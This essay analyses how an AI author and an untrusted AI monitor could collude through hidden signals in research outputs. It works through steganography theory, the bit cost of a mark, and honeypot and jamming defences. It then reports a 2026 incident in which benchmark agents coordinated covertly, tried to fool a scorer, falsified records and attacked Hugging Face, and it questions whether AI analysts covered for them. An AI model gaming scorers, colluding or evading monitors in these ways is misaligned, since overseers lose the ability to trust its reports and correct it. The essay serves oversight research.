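# Hidden collusion signals in AI research outputs that look unusual by nature

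## Untrusted monitors, hidden signals and unusual research

A collusion signal is a feature of an AI system's output that a cooperating reviewer recognizes as a cue to treat the output leniently, but that means nothing to anyone else. Such signals matter when one AI model does a task, a second model reviews the result, and the developer acts on the review. If both models are misaligned, meaning they pursue aims their developer never intended, the first could deliberately do bad work and mark it with a signal, and the second could recognize the signal and approve the work.

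Research makes the problem harder, because people expect new research to look odd. A reviewer would question a meaningless-looking constant in a payroll program, but would probably accept the same constant in code for an experiment that nobody has run before. Many research artifacts (the code, datasets, tables, proofs and manuscripts that research produces) are also hard to reword, because changing a number in a table of results or a step in a proof may make it wrong.

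### Why use a reviewer that might be disloyal

People are the obvious reviewers, but they are slow. A specialist can spend days on one unfamiliar proof, and a model can produce many more in that time. The next option is a trusted model, which is a model, usually a weaker one, that its developers are confident would not deliberately work against them. Much of that confidence comes from the model's weakness, since a model that cannot plan a deception is unlikely to carry one out. But the same weakness limits its ability to review a stronger model's research. Much like a first-year student refereeing a journal paper, it can catch arithmetic slips and missing references but will mostly miss invalid arguments from an author who knows far more.

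An untrusted monitor is an AI system that reviews another's work although it might be misaligned. The model strong enough to check the work is often the one that did it, so the monitor tends to be a copy of that model or a closely related one. *Model Organisms of Collusion* (2026) describes a choice between a trusted monitor that may be unable to evaluate a stronger model's work and an untrusted monitor that may evaluate it well but collude with the model that did it.

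A monitor is "untrusted" when the developer lacks the evidence to rule out that it is dishonest, even though it may be entirely honest.

On routine work, even a weak trusted monitor can compare a program with thousands of similar ones and use existing tests, so a developer has less need for a stronger, untrusted monitor. A new method has no such comparisons or tests. Developers are therefore likely to be most tempted to use untrusted monitors on the work where hidden signals are hardest to spot.

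### Two prisoners and a warden

The standard model of hidden communication is the prisoners' problem, which Gustavus Simmons of Sandia National Laboratories in the United States set out in 1983. According to Simmons (1985), *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, the idea grew out of schemes for verifying arms treaties. Two accomplices in separate cells can write to each other, but the warden's agents carry the letters, and the warden forwards only what he can read and what looks innocent to him. He allows letters because he hopes to fool one prisoner with a forged or altered letter from the other. The prisoners know this and accept it because they have no other way to communicate. They have to hide their escape planning in letters that the warden reads in full.

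In a research review, the author is the prisoner who sends the message, the monitor is the prisoner who receives it, and the developer is the warden. The analogy fits well, apart from two differences that both put the developer at a disadvantage.

Simmons's warden reads the prisoners' letters himself. A developer uses an untrusted monitor because nobody on the staff can follow the work fast enough, which amounts to asking the second prisoner to read the first prisoner's mail and report anything suspicious. The developer can still look at every page but may not understand it.

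The messages also differ in length. An escape plan needs times, places and names, whereas a request for leniency is a single yes or no, and the monitor can infer the rest from the artifact.

The developer has one advantage over the warden. An escape happens only once, but a monitor produces a report on every artifact, and the developer can compare those reports with cases where the right answer is known. A honeypot, which is flawed work that the developer plants to see whether the monitor objects, closely resembles the warden's forged letter.

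*On The Limits of Steganography* (Anderson and Petitcolas, 1998), a survey of methods for hiding the existence of a message, also distinguishes passive wardens, who watch the traffic and raise an alarm, from active wardens, who alter the traffic to destroy any hidden message it might carry. Its examples of active wardens are postal censors, who deleted the X's from lovers' letters, moved the hands of watches in shipments and reworded telegrams. One censor changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased", which kept the plain meaning but evidently disrupted a hidden one, because the recipient wired back to ask whether father was dead or deceased.

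Signal jamming is any processing that replaces or randomises an AI author's arbitrary choices before the monitor sees them. One form is paraphrasing, where another model restates the output in different words.

### What honest work would look like

A passive warden can judge whether an output is suspicious only by comparing it with the cover distribution, which is the range of outputs an honest author would produce and how often each would occur.

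Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, turned this into a statistical test. The warden sees one message and must decide between two explanations: it came from the honest distribution $P_C$, or it came from the distribution $P_S$ that the sender produces when hiding something. He can go wrong by accusing an innocent sender, or by missing a guilty one. How well he can possibly do depends on how far apart the two distributions lie, which Cachin measures by the relative entropy

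$$D(P_C \| P_S) = \sum_c P_C(c)\,\log_2 \frac{P_C(c)}{P_S(c)}.$$

If this is zero, the distributions are identical and reading the message gives the warden no advantage over guessing. If it is at most some small number $\varepsilon$, and the warden must never accuse an innocent sender, then he misses a guilty one with probability at least $2^{-\varepsilon}$. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that probability is at least 93 per cent. The bound weakens quickly as the number of messages grows. With 100 independent messages from the same sender, all honest or all guilty, the exponent is 100 times larger and the lower bound on the warden's chance of missing a guilty sender falls to about 1 in 1,000.

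That is encouraging for a developer whose models write thousands of similar web forms, but much less so for research, where the developer may have only one artifact and never get another from the same distribution.

This analysis also assumes that the warden knows $P_C$. Cachin concedes that a known, fixed cover distribution seems somewhat unrealistic in practice, and Anderson and Petitcolas had earlier argued that a theory of hiding is harder than a theory of secrecy because it depends on a model of the honest message. In a toy example from Cachin, honest messages are long strings of ones and zeros that always contain an even number of ones. A careless sender hides one bit in a way that alters at most two digits and always leaves an odd number of ones. This changes a negligible fraction of the string, yet a warden can catch it every time, provided she knows that honest messages have an even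 number of ones. Nobody has written down the corresponding rules for honest work in a new kind of research.

The developer would have difficulty collecting samples of honest work for comparison. Rerunning the author model on the same task is easy, but if that model is inclined to leave a mark, it may do so every time. A trusted model's attempts at the same research would be honest but weaker and different in style, so even an innocent strong author would stand out against them. Human experts can supply only a few examples, and slowly. *Provably Secure Steganography*, by Hopper, Langford and von Ahn, observes that in many cases nobody has characterised the full distribution of a communication channel, and gives a human being as an example of such a source. The sender doesn't need a description of the distribution if it can draw from it by producing work in its usual way, whereas the developer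 has to reconstruct the distribution from outside.

### Free choices, and a mark that costs ten bits

A hidden signal needs free choices, which are points where several options would serve the stated purpose equally well, so that the option taken can carry information. Anderson and Petitcolas start with synonyms, the simplest case, and then give better examples. A cartographer drawing a small map from a large one must decide which wiggles of a coastline to keep, and many of those decisions are arbitrary. Programmers writing code by hand pushed and popped registers (a processor's small internal stores) in an order that was partly habit. IBM used such habits as "birthmarks" in court against pirates who had copied software from its PC-AT computer.

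Writing research code involves many of these choices, including what to name variables, how to order steps that don't depend on each other, which random seed to use and which example to put in the documentation.

The unit of room is the bit. A choice between two equally likely options holds one bit, a choice among eight holds three, and in general an event with probability $p$ corresponds to $\log_2(1/p)$ bits. Suppose now that a mark is a particular pattern which ordinary outputs show by chance once in 1,000 times. Its cost is

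$$\log_2(1{,}000) \approx 9.97,$$

or about 10 bits. Ten two-way choices, each of which honest authors settle either way equally often, combine in $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ ways, so one particular combination is already rarer than the mark requires.

Ten bits is very little. If only one line in ten of a 2,000-line program contains an open two-way choice, which is a cautious assumption, the program has room for 200 bits, and the mark uses a twentieth of them. Rarer marks need few extra bits, because the number of bits grows with the logarithm of the mark's rarity. A pattern that turns up once in a million honest outputs needs about 20 bits.

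Real choices are seldom so evenly balanced. If honest authors take the usual option nine times in ten, each choice carries only about 0.47 bits on average, and a typical pattern as rare as 1 in 1,000 would need about 21 such choices. Hopper and colleagues use a stricter measure, minimum entropy, which depends only on the most likely output. It equals $\log_2(1/p)$, where $p$ is that output's probability. If honest authors produce one standard piece of boilerplate half the time, the minimum entropy is one bit, even if thousands of variants share the other half. House style, automatic formatting and fixed templates therefore help as defences, because they make the common option more common and leave less room for a hidden signal. But a long program has so much room that cutting it by three quarters still leaves far more than ten bits.

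A colluding pair needs a rare mark mainly because of honeypots, which are artifacts that a developer plants with flaws a competent monitor ought to catch. Suppose the developer plants 50 of them. A monitor that passes everything would miss all 50 flaws and be exposed, while one that passes only marked work would miss just the flaws in artifacts that carry the mark by accident. If one in ten ordinary outputs has the mark, about five of the planted artifacts will have it. If one in 1,000 does, the chance that any of the 50 has it is about 5 per cent.

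These figures assume that the developer's planted work carries the mark only by chance. A developer can get a much sharper test by adding an obvious flaw to an artifact that the suspected author submitted, because the altered version keeps any mark the original had. Simmons's prisoners feared this sort of tampering, so they would only exchange letters they could authenticate.

The same arithmetic shows why searching an artifact for improbable details works badly. Every honest program also has some combination of outcomes at any ten balanced choices, and each combination has the same 1 in 1,024 chance, so improbability alone is not evidence of a signal. A developer who checks 10,000 features and flags each one that appears in fewer than 1 in 1,000 honest programs should expect up to ten flags on an innocent program.

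### Two different things that novelty does

The novelty of research outputs helps a hidden signal in two separate ways, and either can occur without the other.

Novel research leaves the author more free choices. Most competent authors will write nearly the same function to sort a list, because such a function has a conventional form. In a new experiment, which has no conventional form, the author must name quantities that had no names, set thresholds nobody has set before and choose among several reasonable analyses. At many of those points, an honest author could have chosen differently.

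When research is novel, the developer also has no reliable picture of what honest work looks like. Even if the author had little room to hide a signal, the developer would not know which values were surprising.

A chatty email meets the first condition but not the second. Its author could have phrased almost every sentence in many other ways, but people have read so many emails that they would notice a strange phrase. A table of readings from a new kind of instrument is the reverse. The layout is fixed and the numbers come from the instrument, so an honest author has almost no freedom. But nobody yet knows what the numbers should be, so a dishonest author could alter a few digits without anyone finding them odd.

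These cases need different remedies. In principle, the developer can change the extra free choices as freely as the author made them. Anderson and Petitcolas make this point about pictures, where the warden can add as much noise as the sender can without spoiling the image. A developer can rename the variables, reorder the independent steps and draw a new random seed, which erases anything the author stored there. This jamming requires no knowledge of the cover distribution. It wouldn't work on the table of readings, because the digits are the content and the developer must not change them. The developer instead has to check whether the numbers are right, for instance by taking the readings again.

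Hidden signals are difficult to remove from an artifact when nobody can tell which of its details are arbitrary. Anderson and Petitcolas say an active warden can replace a hidden message with noise if the warden models the communication as well as the communicating parties do, and if the content separates cleanly from the part that is free to vary. Routine code comes reasonably close to meeting both conditions, but new research tends to meet neither. Suppose a training method uses a step size of 0.00037. That number could be left over from an early trial, or it could be the discovery that makes the method work, or it could be a hidden signal. The developer could round it to 0.0004 to remove a possible signal, but that might break the method.

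Researchers can measure how often an honest model produces details that look like hidden signals, and this rate strongly affects how much weight an odd detail deserves. They can also test for a hidden signal without relying on the cover distribution, by measuring how much more a suspected reader gains from the message than a comparable reader who does not know the code. This difference is called the steganographic gap.

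### Recognition without a signal

A monitor can be lenient towards an author even if no signal passed between them. If the two are copies of one model, the monitor may recognise the author's habits of phrasing and layout. It may also favour those habits without recognising the author or intending to help. For example, a model that tends to write proofs in a certain way may rate proofs written that way as clearer.

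The author puts a deliberate signal only into work that it wants approved, so the signal gives the monitor information about that particular artifact. A recognisable style is present in everything the author writes, good or bad, and the monitor can learn little more from it than that one of its own kind wrote the work.

The developer can measure this difference in the monitor's ratings. Plain favouritism should raise them across all of the author's work, including honest work and honeypots made in the author's style, while leniency in response to a signal should appear only on the marked artifacts. A monitor that rates its own copies' work slightly too high therefore has a bias, which adjusting the scores might partly correct, but the high ratings are poor evidence of collusion.

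A misaligned monitor that recognizes its sibling's style might collude without any signal by passing all of its sibling's work. As already described, it would then also pass the flaws the developer planted to test it. To sabotage some work and still do well on the tests, the pair needs a way to tell sabotage from planted flaws. They could use a signal, or the monitor could notice by itself that a planted flaw looks staged. Jamming cannot prevent the latter, because the clue comes from the developer's own work.

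### Whether the two must agree on a code beforehand

Simmons's prisoners can be thought of as accomplices who had time to make arrangements before their arrest, but two AI systems may not have had that chance. Anderson and Petitcolas report that people in the field had long assumed that hiding a message from a capable opponent required a secret shared in advance. They then showed that, under some conditions, a published encryption key could replace the shared secret.

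Parties without a key can still try to guess what signal the other would use. *How dangerous is encoded reasoning* describes this as coordination without prior communication, in which each side looks for a focal point, the option it thinks the other would choose by default. For example, two strangers who must meet in Paris on a given day, with no place arranged, might both try the Eiffel Tower. Copies of one model are unusually well placed to coordinate this way because each can consider what it would choose itself. But the developer can put the same question to a third copy and use the answer to imitate either party.

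Pairing systems from different companies may not prevent hidden signalling. In an October 2026 Singapore AI Safety Fellowship study, covered by the French technology site Clubic in *Une IA d’Anthropic cache un message dans les étoiles*, models were asked to hide short messages in images. The other company's model read 44 of 50 messages from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 42 of 50 from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The models shared no key, but the readers knew that an image might contain a message. A monitor reviewing manuscripts would not be told this, though it might look for a signal if it were already inclined to collude. It would also have far less to recover than a sentence, since one bit would be enough.

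Researchers have tested collusion with untrusted monitors by instructing models to collude, mostly on routine programming tasks, and found that rewriting the outputs weakened the signals. Rewriting should work best on this kind of task because the conventions are familiar, a developer can run the rewritten program to check that it still works, and the code contains few unusual details, such as a step size of 0.00037, that may or may not be essential.

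## The 2026 Hugging Face investigation and its AI analysts

In the summer of 2026, three researchers investigated a break-in by OpenAI's AI agents at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents had left far more text than three people could read, so the researchers relied on an untrusted monitor, giving most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. About 5 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on the same model.

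In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe the incident and, at unusual length, their doubts about the AI analysts they used. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour. Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of AI systems that might be misaligned.

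### How the agents found each other

OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through one specified weakness. Between 30 and 40 per cent of the target programs cannot be broken into that way, which the benchmark's developers did not intend. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated. But they all used one internal store of software packages, and some that were stuck on impossible tasks noticed they could leave messages for each other there.

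Roughly 1,200 agents used the resulting message board between July 8 and July 13, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents went on to attack Hugging Face. Most tried to find out how the benchmark's automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. They could already produce the correct answers, but wrongly believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them.

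The agents readily helped each other. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own task because the results would help the others. Of the 533 agents active on the board when the attack began to grow rapidly, over 90 per cent soon joined in. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack were instances of a research model that OpenAI had not intended for release, and nearly all the rest were instances of Sol.

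OpenAI learned that its agents were responsible only about a week after the attack, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). Any outside investigation therefore had to reconstruct events from the records.

### Too much to read

The investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises, in three visits between July 29 and August 16. They started with about 80 transcripts and ended with about 1,300. Each transcript recorded one agent's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. They also had a copy of the message board with 1.2 million entries, mostly file fragments.

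Wijk and colleagues say the transcripts often ran to many millions of tokens (words or parts of words). Even a transcript of one million tokens, or about 750,000 English words, would take 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. At that length, reading all 1,300 would take 65,000 hours, which is more than 30 years of full-time work. Three people working for six days would each have had to read about 72 transcripts a day to cover them all.

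The investigators used roughly $400,000 in free API credits from OpenAI to run its models. Most of the analysis had several layers. For each of twelve kinds of behaviour, such as deceiving humans or helping other agents for no benefit, Sol read every transcript in pieces small enough to process at once. It listed the most relevant entries in each piece, explained what was happening and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Another analyst then read the top-rated entries and a sample of the rest, looked further into some transcripts and wrote up its conclusions. The investigators read those write-ups, along with passages that the analysts had usually selected.

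A serious incident could be lost at any of these layers. Sol might not list it or might rate it a 2, or the second analyst might leave it out of the write-up, and the person reading the final write-up wouldn't know it was missing. The analysts still produced well over a thousand pages, and the investigators didn't have time to read much of what two of the twelve searches had produced on joint projects and team structures.

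Sol was therefore both a reviewer of the transcripts and an author, since its reports were themselves research that the investigators had to decide whether to believe.

### Why the investigators doubted their analysts

Ordinary mistakes were the best documented problem. While preparing an early chart, one analyst overlooked a large amount of data, and the investigators didn't realise for some time. Another made up differences between two sets of transcripts and reported them. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, agents had falsified small parts of their own records, and an early search for deception missed this. Wijk and colleagues expect other errors remain. They think a reasonable human researcher with similar instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the ones they found.

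The investigators also found that Sol often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face code repository, with a harmless-looking description. The analyst that wrote this up did not clearly say that it was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analyst to review the case, it suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound *too* concerning, because the agent had approval from the other agents on the message board and might have believed that the repository's owner had agreed too.

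The investigators saw no outright lie from either analyst and no specific evidence that either had understated the deception on purpose, which makes the episode hard to interpret. An analyst that has read a long first-person account may adopt the narrator's view without meaning to protect anyone, as people also do. But an analyst that wanted to protect the agent could have written the same two assessments.

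Changing the prompts improved the results somewhat, which suggests that at least some of the problems came from how Sol approached the task. The improvement is weak evidence about whether Sol also had a motive to mislead, because a dishonest analyst would have reason to fix the problems its employers had noticed.

The third doubt was about deliberate deception, which the investigators say their method did not protect against. They had reason to worry, because AI agents sometimes lie and other instances of Sol had just cooperated extensively in activity they knew was unwanted. The investigators add that reading the transcripts "could have increased the salience of colluding with other agents."

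A language model's behaviour depends heavily on the text it has just read. Sol was reading page after page in which similar models called each other peers, described helping as fair or altruistic, and explained why they would go along with things they knew were out of scope. If Sol had any tendency to cover for other agents, this material could plausibly bring it out, even though Sol might report a bank's accounting fraud faithfully.

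If the agents' arguments for helping each other influenced the AI analysts, the influence would come from the plain meaning of the text and would not require a collusion signal. Signal jamming would do little to prevent this, because a paraphrase that preserved the arguments would also preserve whatever effect they had. Showing the analysts only the agents' actions might work better, but OpenAI and the investigators had agreed that the investigation would cover what the agents were thinking.

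Some evidence suggests that text of this kind affects these models. Most agents that came across the message board joined in, and some cited their peers' participation as a reason to continue. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Will Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation (not the Anderson of the 1998 steganography survey) takes the incident as a sign that misalignment can spread between instances. When the context leads one instance to misbehave, he argues, others are likely to follow. But he points out that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so they may have been easy to persuade. The analysts had no impossible task to escape and nothing obvious to gain from the agents' success.

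The agents' record on reporting each other is similarly hard to apply. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none of them did. Some reasoned that reporting wasn't their job or that they had no way to do it, but an analyst whose job was to report could not use either excuse. Sol also ran the search, so anyone who suspects Sol of covering for other agents has to treat that count with caution too.

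### What spot checks can catch

The investigators' main safeguard was to check the analysts' work by hand where they could. This works best when an answer is hard to find but easy to confirm. To learn whether OpenAI had given them most of the relevant transcripts, they picked 100 random messages from the board, excluding file fragments, and told an analyst to find the exact point in the transcripts where an agent had written each one.

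| Result of the search | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the author and the exact action | 93 |
| Found the likely author but not the action | 6 |
| Found no author | 1 |

From this, Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board. An AI analyst would have trouble faking a result like the 93, because a person can open the transcript at the stated place and check whether the message is there. It could more easily leave out a message it had found, but that would make the dataset look less complete and raise more questions.

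In an earlier round of tracing, during the second visit, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts. Fifteen of the sampled messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators' analyst could trace only three to their authors. OpenAI repeated the exercise with around 300 such messages and traced about a quarter. This confirmed that most of the relevant activity was missing, and OpenAI supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had.

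The same exercise gives a rare measurement of how much an analyst could miss. When OpenAI searched more thoroughly, it found authors for six of the original 15 messages, twice as many as the investigators' analyst had. The analyst had therefore missed half of the findable authors, which can be explained without suspecting Sol of anything. Fifteen messages are too few for a reliable error rate.

Tracing can establish who wrote a message, but not whether Sol described the author's intentions fairly. The investigators' conclusions about motives depended much more on the analysts' judgement. For example, Sol classified 97 of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour as interested in information about the scorer or access to it. That figure supports one of the investigation's main conclusions, but the investigators did not have time to check the classifications carefully.

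In principle, random checks could cover judgements like these too. Suppose the analysts distort a share $f$ of their findings, and a person who checks a distorted finding recognises the problem with probability $r$. The chance that $n$ random checks expose at least one distortion is then

$$1-(1-fr)^n.$$

If one finding in 100 is distorted and the checker always recognises a distortion, 50 checks have about a 39 per cent chance of catching a distorted finding. If the checker recognises only half of the distortions, the chance falls to 22 per cent, and raising it to 95 per cent takes about 600 checks. Each check might mean reading a long stretch of transcript, so 600 would be a lot of work.

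Omissions are harder to catch, because someone who checks a sample of the analysts' findings will never see what the analysts left out. The only way to find omissions is to sample the transcripts themselves. The investigators did read some randomly chosen passages, but random reading rarely turns up rare events. Suppose five of the 1,300 transcripts contained something that Sol had concealed. Someone who read 30 full transcripts would have an 11 per cent chance of opening at least one of the five, and at 50 hours each, the reading would take 1,500 hours. The investigators acknowledge this limit in their search for attempts to deceive humans. They say they can't rule out much stronger examples than the ones they found, especially if there were only a few.

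A better test would use planted material, like the honeypots described earlier. The investigators could insert invented misconduct into copies of some transcripts and count how often the analysts reported it. They could also write up the same misconduct twice, once with talk of helping peers and once without, to see whether such talk made Sol more lenient. This would measure carelessness and sympathy quite well. It would be less reliable if an analyst was deliberately deceiving them and recognised the planted passages, although examining the analyst's internal workings as it reads might help.

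Using a different company's model is an easier precaution. Will Anderson argues that a monitor should always be a different model from the one it watches, ideally from a different family, because instances of one model tend to fail together. The investigators used OpenAI models, mostly Sol, with GPT-5.6 Terra for one classification task. Wijk and colleagues do not say whether they could have used another company's model. OpenAI might well have objected to sending an unreleased model's raw reasoning to a competitor's system, since it let the investigators publish only thirty verbatim excerpts of that reasoning.

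Using a second model family would at least have produced disagreements for people to look into. If Sol labeled an episode a routine test and another company's model labeled it fraud, the investigators would know which transcript to read. Two families could still share a blind spot, and the image experiment reported by Clubic suggests that models from different companies can sometimes read each other's hidden messages. But a model's unintended bias toward agents from its own family seems less likely to extend to a competitor's agents.

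### Private words in a public place

A spot check also depends on the checker understanding the passage, which the investigators often found difficult. The agents wrote their messages as folder names, which had a length limit, so they ran words together and abbreviated heavily. They also gave ordinary words private meanings. An agent was "poisoned" if it had seen the answer to its task illegitimately, because it expected the scorer to disqualify it. "PHASEONE" was an agent's name, but until their third visit the investigators thought it was a stage in some joint project. They still don't know what the agents meant by "binding the forge".

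Other agents seemed to understand the messages much better. The first message on the main board asked for help but said little more than that a bug had "no consumer", meaning that no other part of the program used its output. Wijk and colleagues observed that agents often seemed to understand such fragments immediately, and suggest that they shared context because they were instances of the same or similar models working on similar tasks. An analyst running on Sol might also share some of that context.

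A passive warden would have had almost no chance of spotting a hidden signal in this material, because one more peculiar phrase would not have stood out among thousands of messages that all looked peculiar. An agent that wanted to mark its transcript for a sympathetic analyst could have done so in many places.

But nothing suggests that any agent tried. The agents coordinated mostly in readable text, and this was covert because it happened in a package store, where OpenAI wasn't expecting conversation. Their private reasoning was readable too. One wrote, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". The files were in code only in the sense that the agents had compressed and split them for transmission, mostly with standard tools, and the investigators' software could decode 4,489 of the 5,855 files they identified. However, 28 files had a format typical of OpenSSL, a common encryption program,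 and people opened only a small fraction of the total.

Some agents used cryptography openly. After one accidentally impersonated another, 19 agents published keys and signed 429 messages so that others could verify who sent them. Simmons's prisoners insisted on authentication for much the same reason, but they also wanted to hide information in their letters, and there is no sign that these agents did.

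The investigators found no hidden signal addressed to their analysts. This is weak evidence of absence, since none of their twelve searches was designed to look for one, and they say they are "not confident" they would have detected deception by Sol. Still, the agents had little reason to write for a future investigator. The AI reader they had in mind was the benchmark's scorer, which they hoped to fool rather than ask for help. The incident is good evidence that AI agents will collaborate without permission, but it is not an example of a collusion signal.

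### The terms OpenAI set

Much of the published criticism concerned OpenAI's control over the investigation. OpenAI requested the investigation and defined the period it would cover. Forlini gives that period as July 7 to July 13. It formally began on June 26, but nearly all the data the investigators reviewed dated from July 7 or later. The investigators could answer seven agreed questions, one of which OpenAI had added. The scope excluded earlier message boards that agents had used during training, as well as the agents' continued intrusion into OpenAI's own systems after July 13.

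METR had wanted a broader investigation. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR had earlier proposed that AI companies log such incidents and open the most serious ones to deeper investigation, including into the agents' underlying "motives". The agreed questions covered the agents' reasoning, but not how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern or whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances.

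The investigators could not run the research model behind most of the attack because OpenAI had deactivated it and cut off access even for its own researchers. So they couldn't rerun it in the same situation with one detail changed, which would have been the most direct way to learn why it acted as it did. Forlini points out that OpenAI's report, published on the same day, omitted the prompt its researchers had given the agents.

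In online discussion, some readers objected to calling the investigation independent, because OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report and would decide whether to invite the same people back after the next incident. Others said the team was far too small, and that using Sol as an analyst would fail completely if the models were colluding.

Wijk and colleagues had conceded much of this in advance. They explain that METR depends on strong working relationships with AI companies, and that they knew a harsh experience might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in. They say these considerations affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, though they stand by their substantive conclusions. They took no payment apart from the free credits. They also say that OpenAI removed nothing important to those conclusions, except where the report notes it.

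OpenAI was also more forthcoming than the original terms required. It had planned a single two-day visit but invited the investigators back twice, supplied far more transcripts when tracing exposed the gap, and raised the limit on how fast they could run Sol from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. The higher limit helped them get through more data in the time they had, but by giving more of the reading to Sol. With more people and more weeks on site, they could have read more of the transcripts themselves.

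## How strange ordinary AI language and research code are

An odd phrase in an AI system's work is evidence of a collusion signal only if honest systems rarely produce phrases like it. The private vocabulary of the Hugging Face message board is a poor guide to how often honest systems do, because those agents were cheating under unusual conditions. A 2026 study by Emergence, a New York company, is a better guide. The company develops autonomous AI agents and works to keep them within bounds, according to Northeastern Global News' *AI agents are developing odd dialects humans struggle to follow* (2026).

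### Eight simulated worlds

Emergence ran eight virtual worlds with ten agents each. Seven worlds each used one developer's models, and the eighth mixed models from different developers. The agents managed resources, built tools, talked and voted on shared decisions. Most worlds ran for 16 days. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Did Not Invent a Secret Language* (2026), a commentary on the study, reports more than 850,000 model calls in total and lists Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.5 among the models. The agents also had trust scores that they could lose, so they had plenty of reason to talk about trust.

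Within days, the agents had developed their own vocabulary without being asked to. In the mixed world, agents used "cold read" 1,472 times to mean a check by someone with no stake in the result. Claude agents wrote "name-first" for putting your own name to a claim. OpenAI agents wrote "clean null" for a confirmed absence of a signal, which counts as evidence in itself. Mistral agents repeated "ledger remembers who", a reminder that the record keeps what you did, about 5,000 times.

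Much of this vocabulary is about checking other people's work, so it could easily turn up in a research review. One Claude agent described "a paper that ate three cold hands and got more honest each time", meaning that the paper had been through three independent reviews and improved after each. SmarterArticles argues that such sentences are compression and not a cipher, since a reader who knows what a cold read is can work out the rest. That seems right for the published examples, but they are probably clearer than the rest, because somebody had to decode an example before a newspaper could explain it.

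The popular phrases would make poor collusion signals. Agents in the mixed world used "cold read" about 92 times a day, far too often for it to single out one piece of work. A colluding pair would need a rarer phrase, but among so many new phrases, a rare one would look like slang that had not caught on.

### How the messages came to be "opaque"

The Insider's reporters studied the laboratory's full report, and their article *ИИ-агенты во время эксперимента придумали собственные «сюрреалистические диалекты» для общения* gives the clearest account of the measurements. It puts the share of opaque messages at 40 per cent in the Gemini world, 35 per cent in the OpenAI world and 30 per cent in the Claude world.

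Language models judged whether a technically trained observer could recover the general meaning of a message. The percentages are therefore one set of models' predictions about an imaginary reader. The Insider stresses that they are not the share of messages that people on the research team failed to decipher.

Other coverage gave higher figures than The Insider. Euronews' *AI chatbots developed a secret language that baffled humans, study says* (2026) reported that up to half of the messages became unintelligible to humans. SmarterArticles attributes figures for the first days of the runs to human reviewers, about 55 per cent for Gemini, 50 per cent for OpenAI and over 40 per cent for Claude. Point.md's *Chatboții de inteligență artificială au dezvoltat un limbaj secret*, which relays the Euronews story, has the same numbers. They could be early peaks, with The Insider's figures as averages,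 but that would be hard to reconcile with ČT24's *AI agenti si při komunikaci tvoří vlastní zkratky, kterým vědci často nerozumí*, which reported that people found the conversations harder to follow the longer they went on. The Insider's figures deserve more trust because its reporters had the full report and describe how the judging worked.

A model judge can err in either direction. If it resembles the model that wrote the message, it may find shorthand clear that would baffle a person. If it sees a message without the earlier conversation, it may call something opaque that a person reading the whole thread would follow easily. Even modest error rates matter. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that the judge catches 90 per cent of truly opaque messages and also marks 15 per cent of clear ones as opaque. A reported rate of 40 per cent then corresponds to a true rate of

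$$\frac{0.40-0.15}{0.90-0.15}\approx 33\text{ per cent},$$

and a reported 30 per cent corresponds to 20 per cent. Having people read a few hundred of the same messages would show how large the correction should be.

These figures also don't justify ranking the models. When Emergence ran each configuration of an earlier 15-day study several times, specific numbers varied between runs, but the overall character of each world did not. The five-point gap between the Gemini and OpenAI worlds could easily be variation of this kind. SmarterArticles adds that, by late September 2026, the study had not been peer-reviewed and Emergence had not released the full transcripts, so outsiders could not repeat the analysis.

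Even if the true rates are half the reported ones, an alarm triggered by every opaque message would be useless. The laboratory's researchers point out that shared jargon alone isn't evidence of deliberate concealment. People who work together develop it too. Tony Thorne, a slang specialist at King's College London, compared the agents' talk to professional jargon, which only insiders understand.

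The change was also so fast that a developer who sampled honest messages on the first day to estimate the cover distribution would have had an outdated sample before the run ended.

### Why agents stop writing plainly

The most likely innocent explanation is that agents are saving effort. According to ČT24, Niall Curry of the University of Birmingham suggested to The Guardian that agents may be trying to communicate more efficiently and cut computing costs.

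An experiment supports this explanation. *GlossoGen* (2026) put language-model agents through a simulated emergency in which each had information the others lacked and messages had a limited budget. Sufficiently capable models developed new, non-English languages when they had both a tight budget and a postmortem stage to review what had happened. The languages had grammatical rules that could produce new expressions. New agents could learn them, as could some models too weak to have invented one.

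That last result is useful to a developer because a trusted model that could never create such a dialect might still learn one and translate it for human readers. If the monitor received only the translation, this would also block any signal hidden in the original choice of phrase.

Training can have a similar effect to a message budget. In 2017, researchers at Facebook trained two agents to negotiate with each other but did not reward them for using grammatical English. The agents began to write repetitive strings that scored well but read like nonsense. According to SmarterArticles, the researchers changed the training to keep the language humanlike, and the press misreported this as a panicked shutdown.

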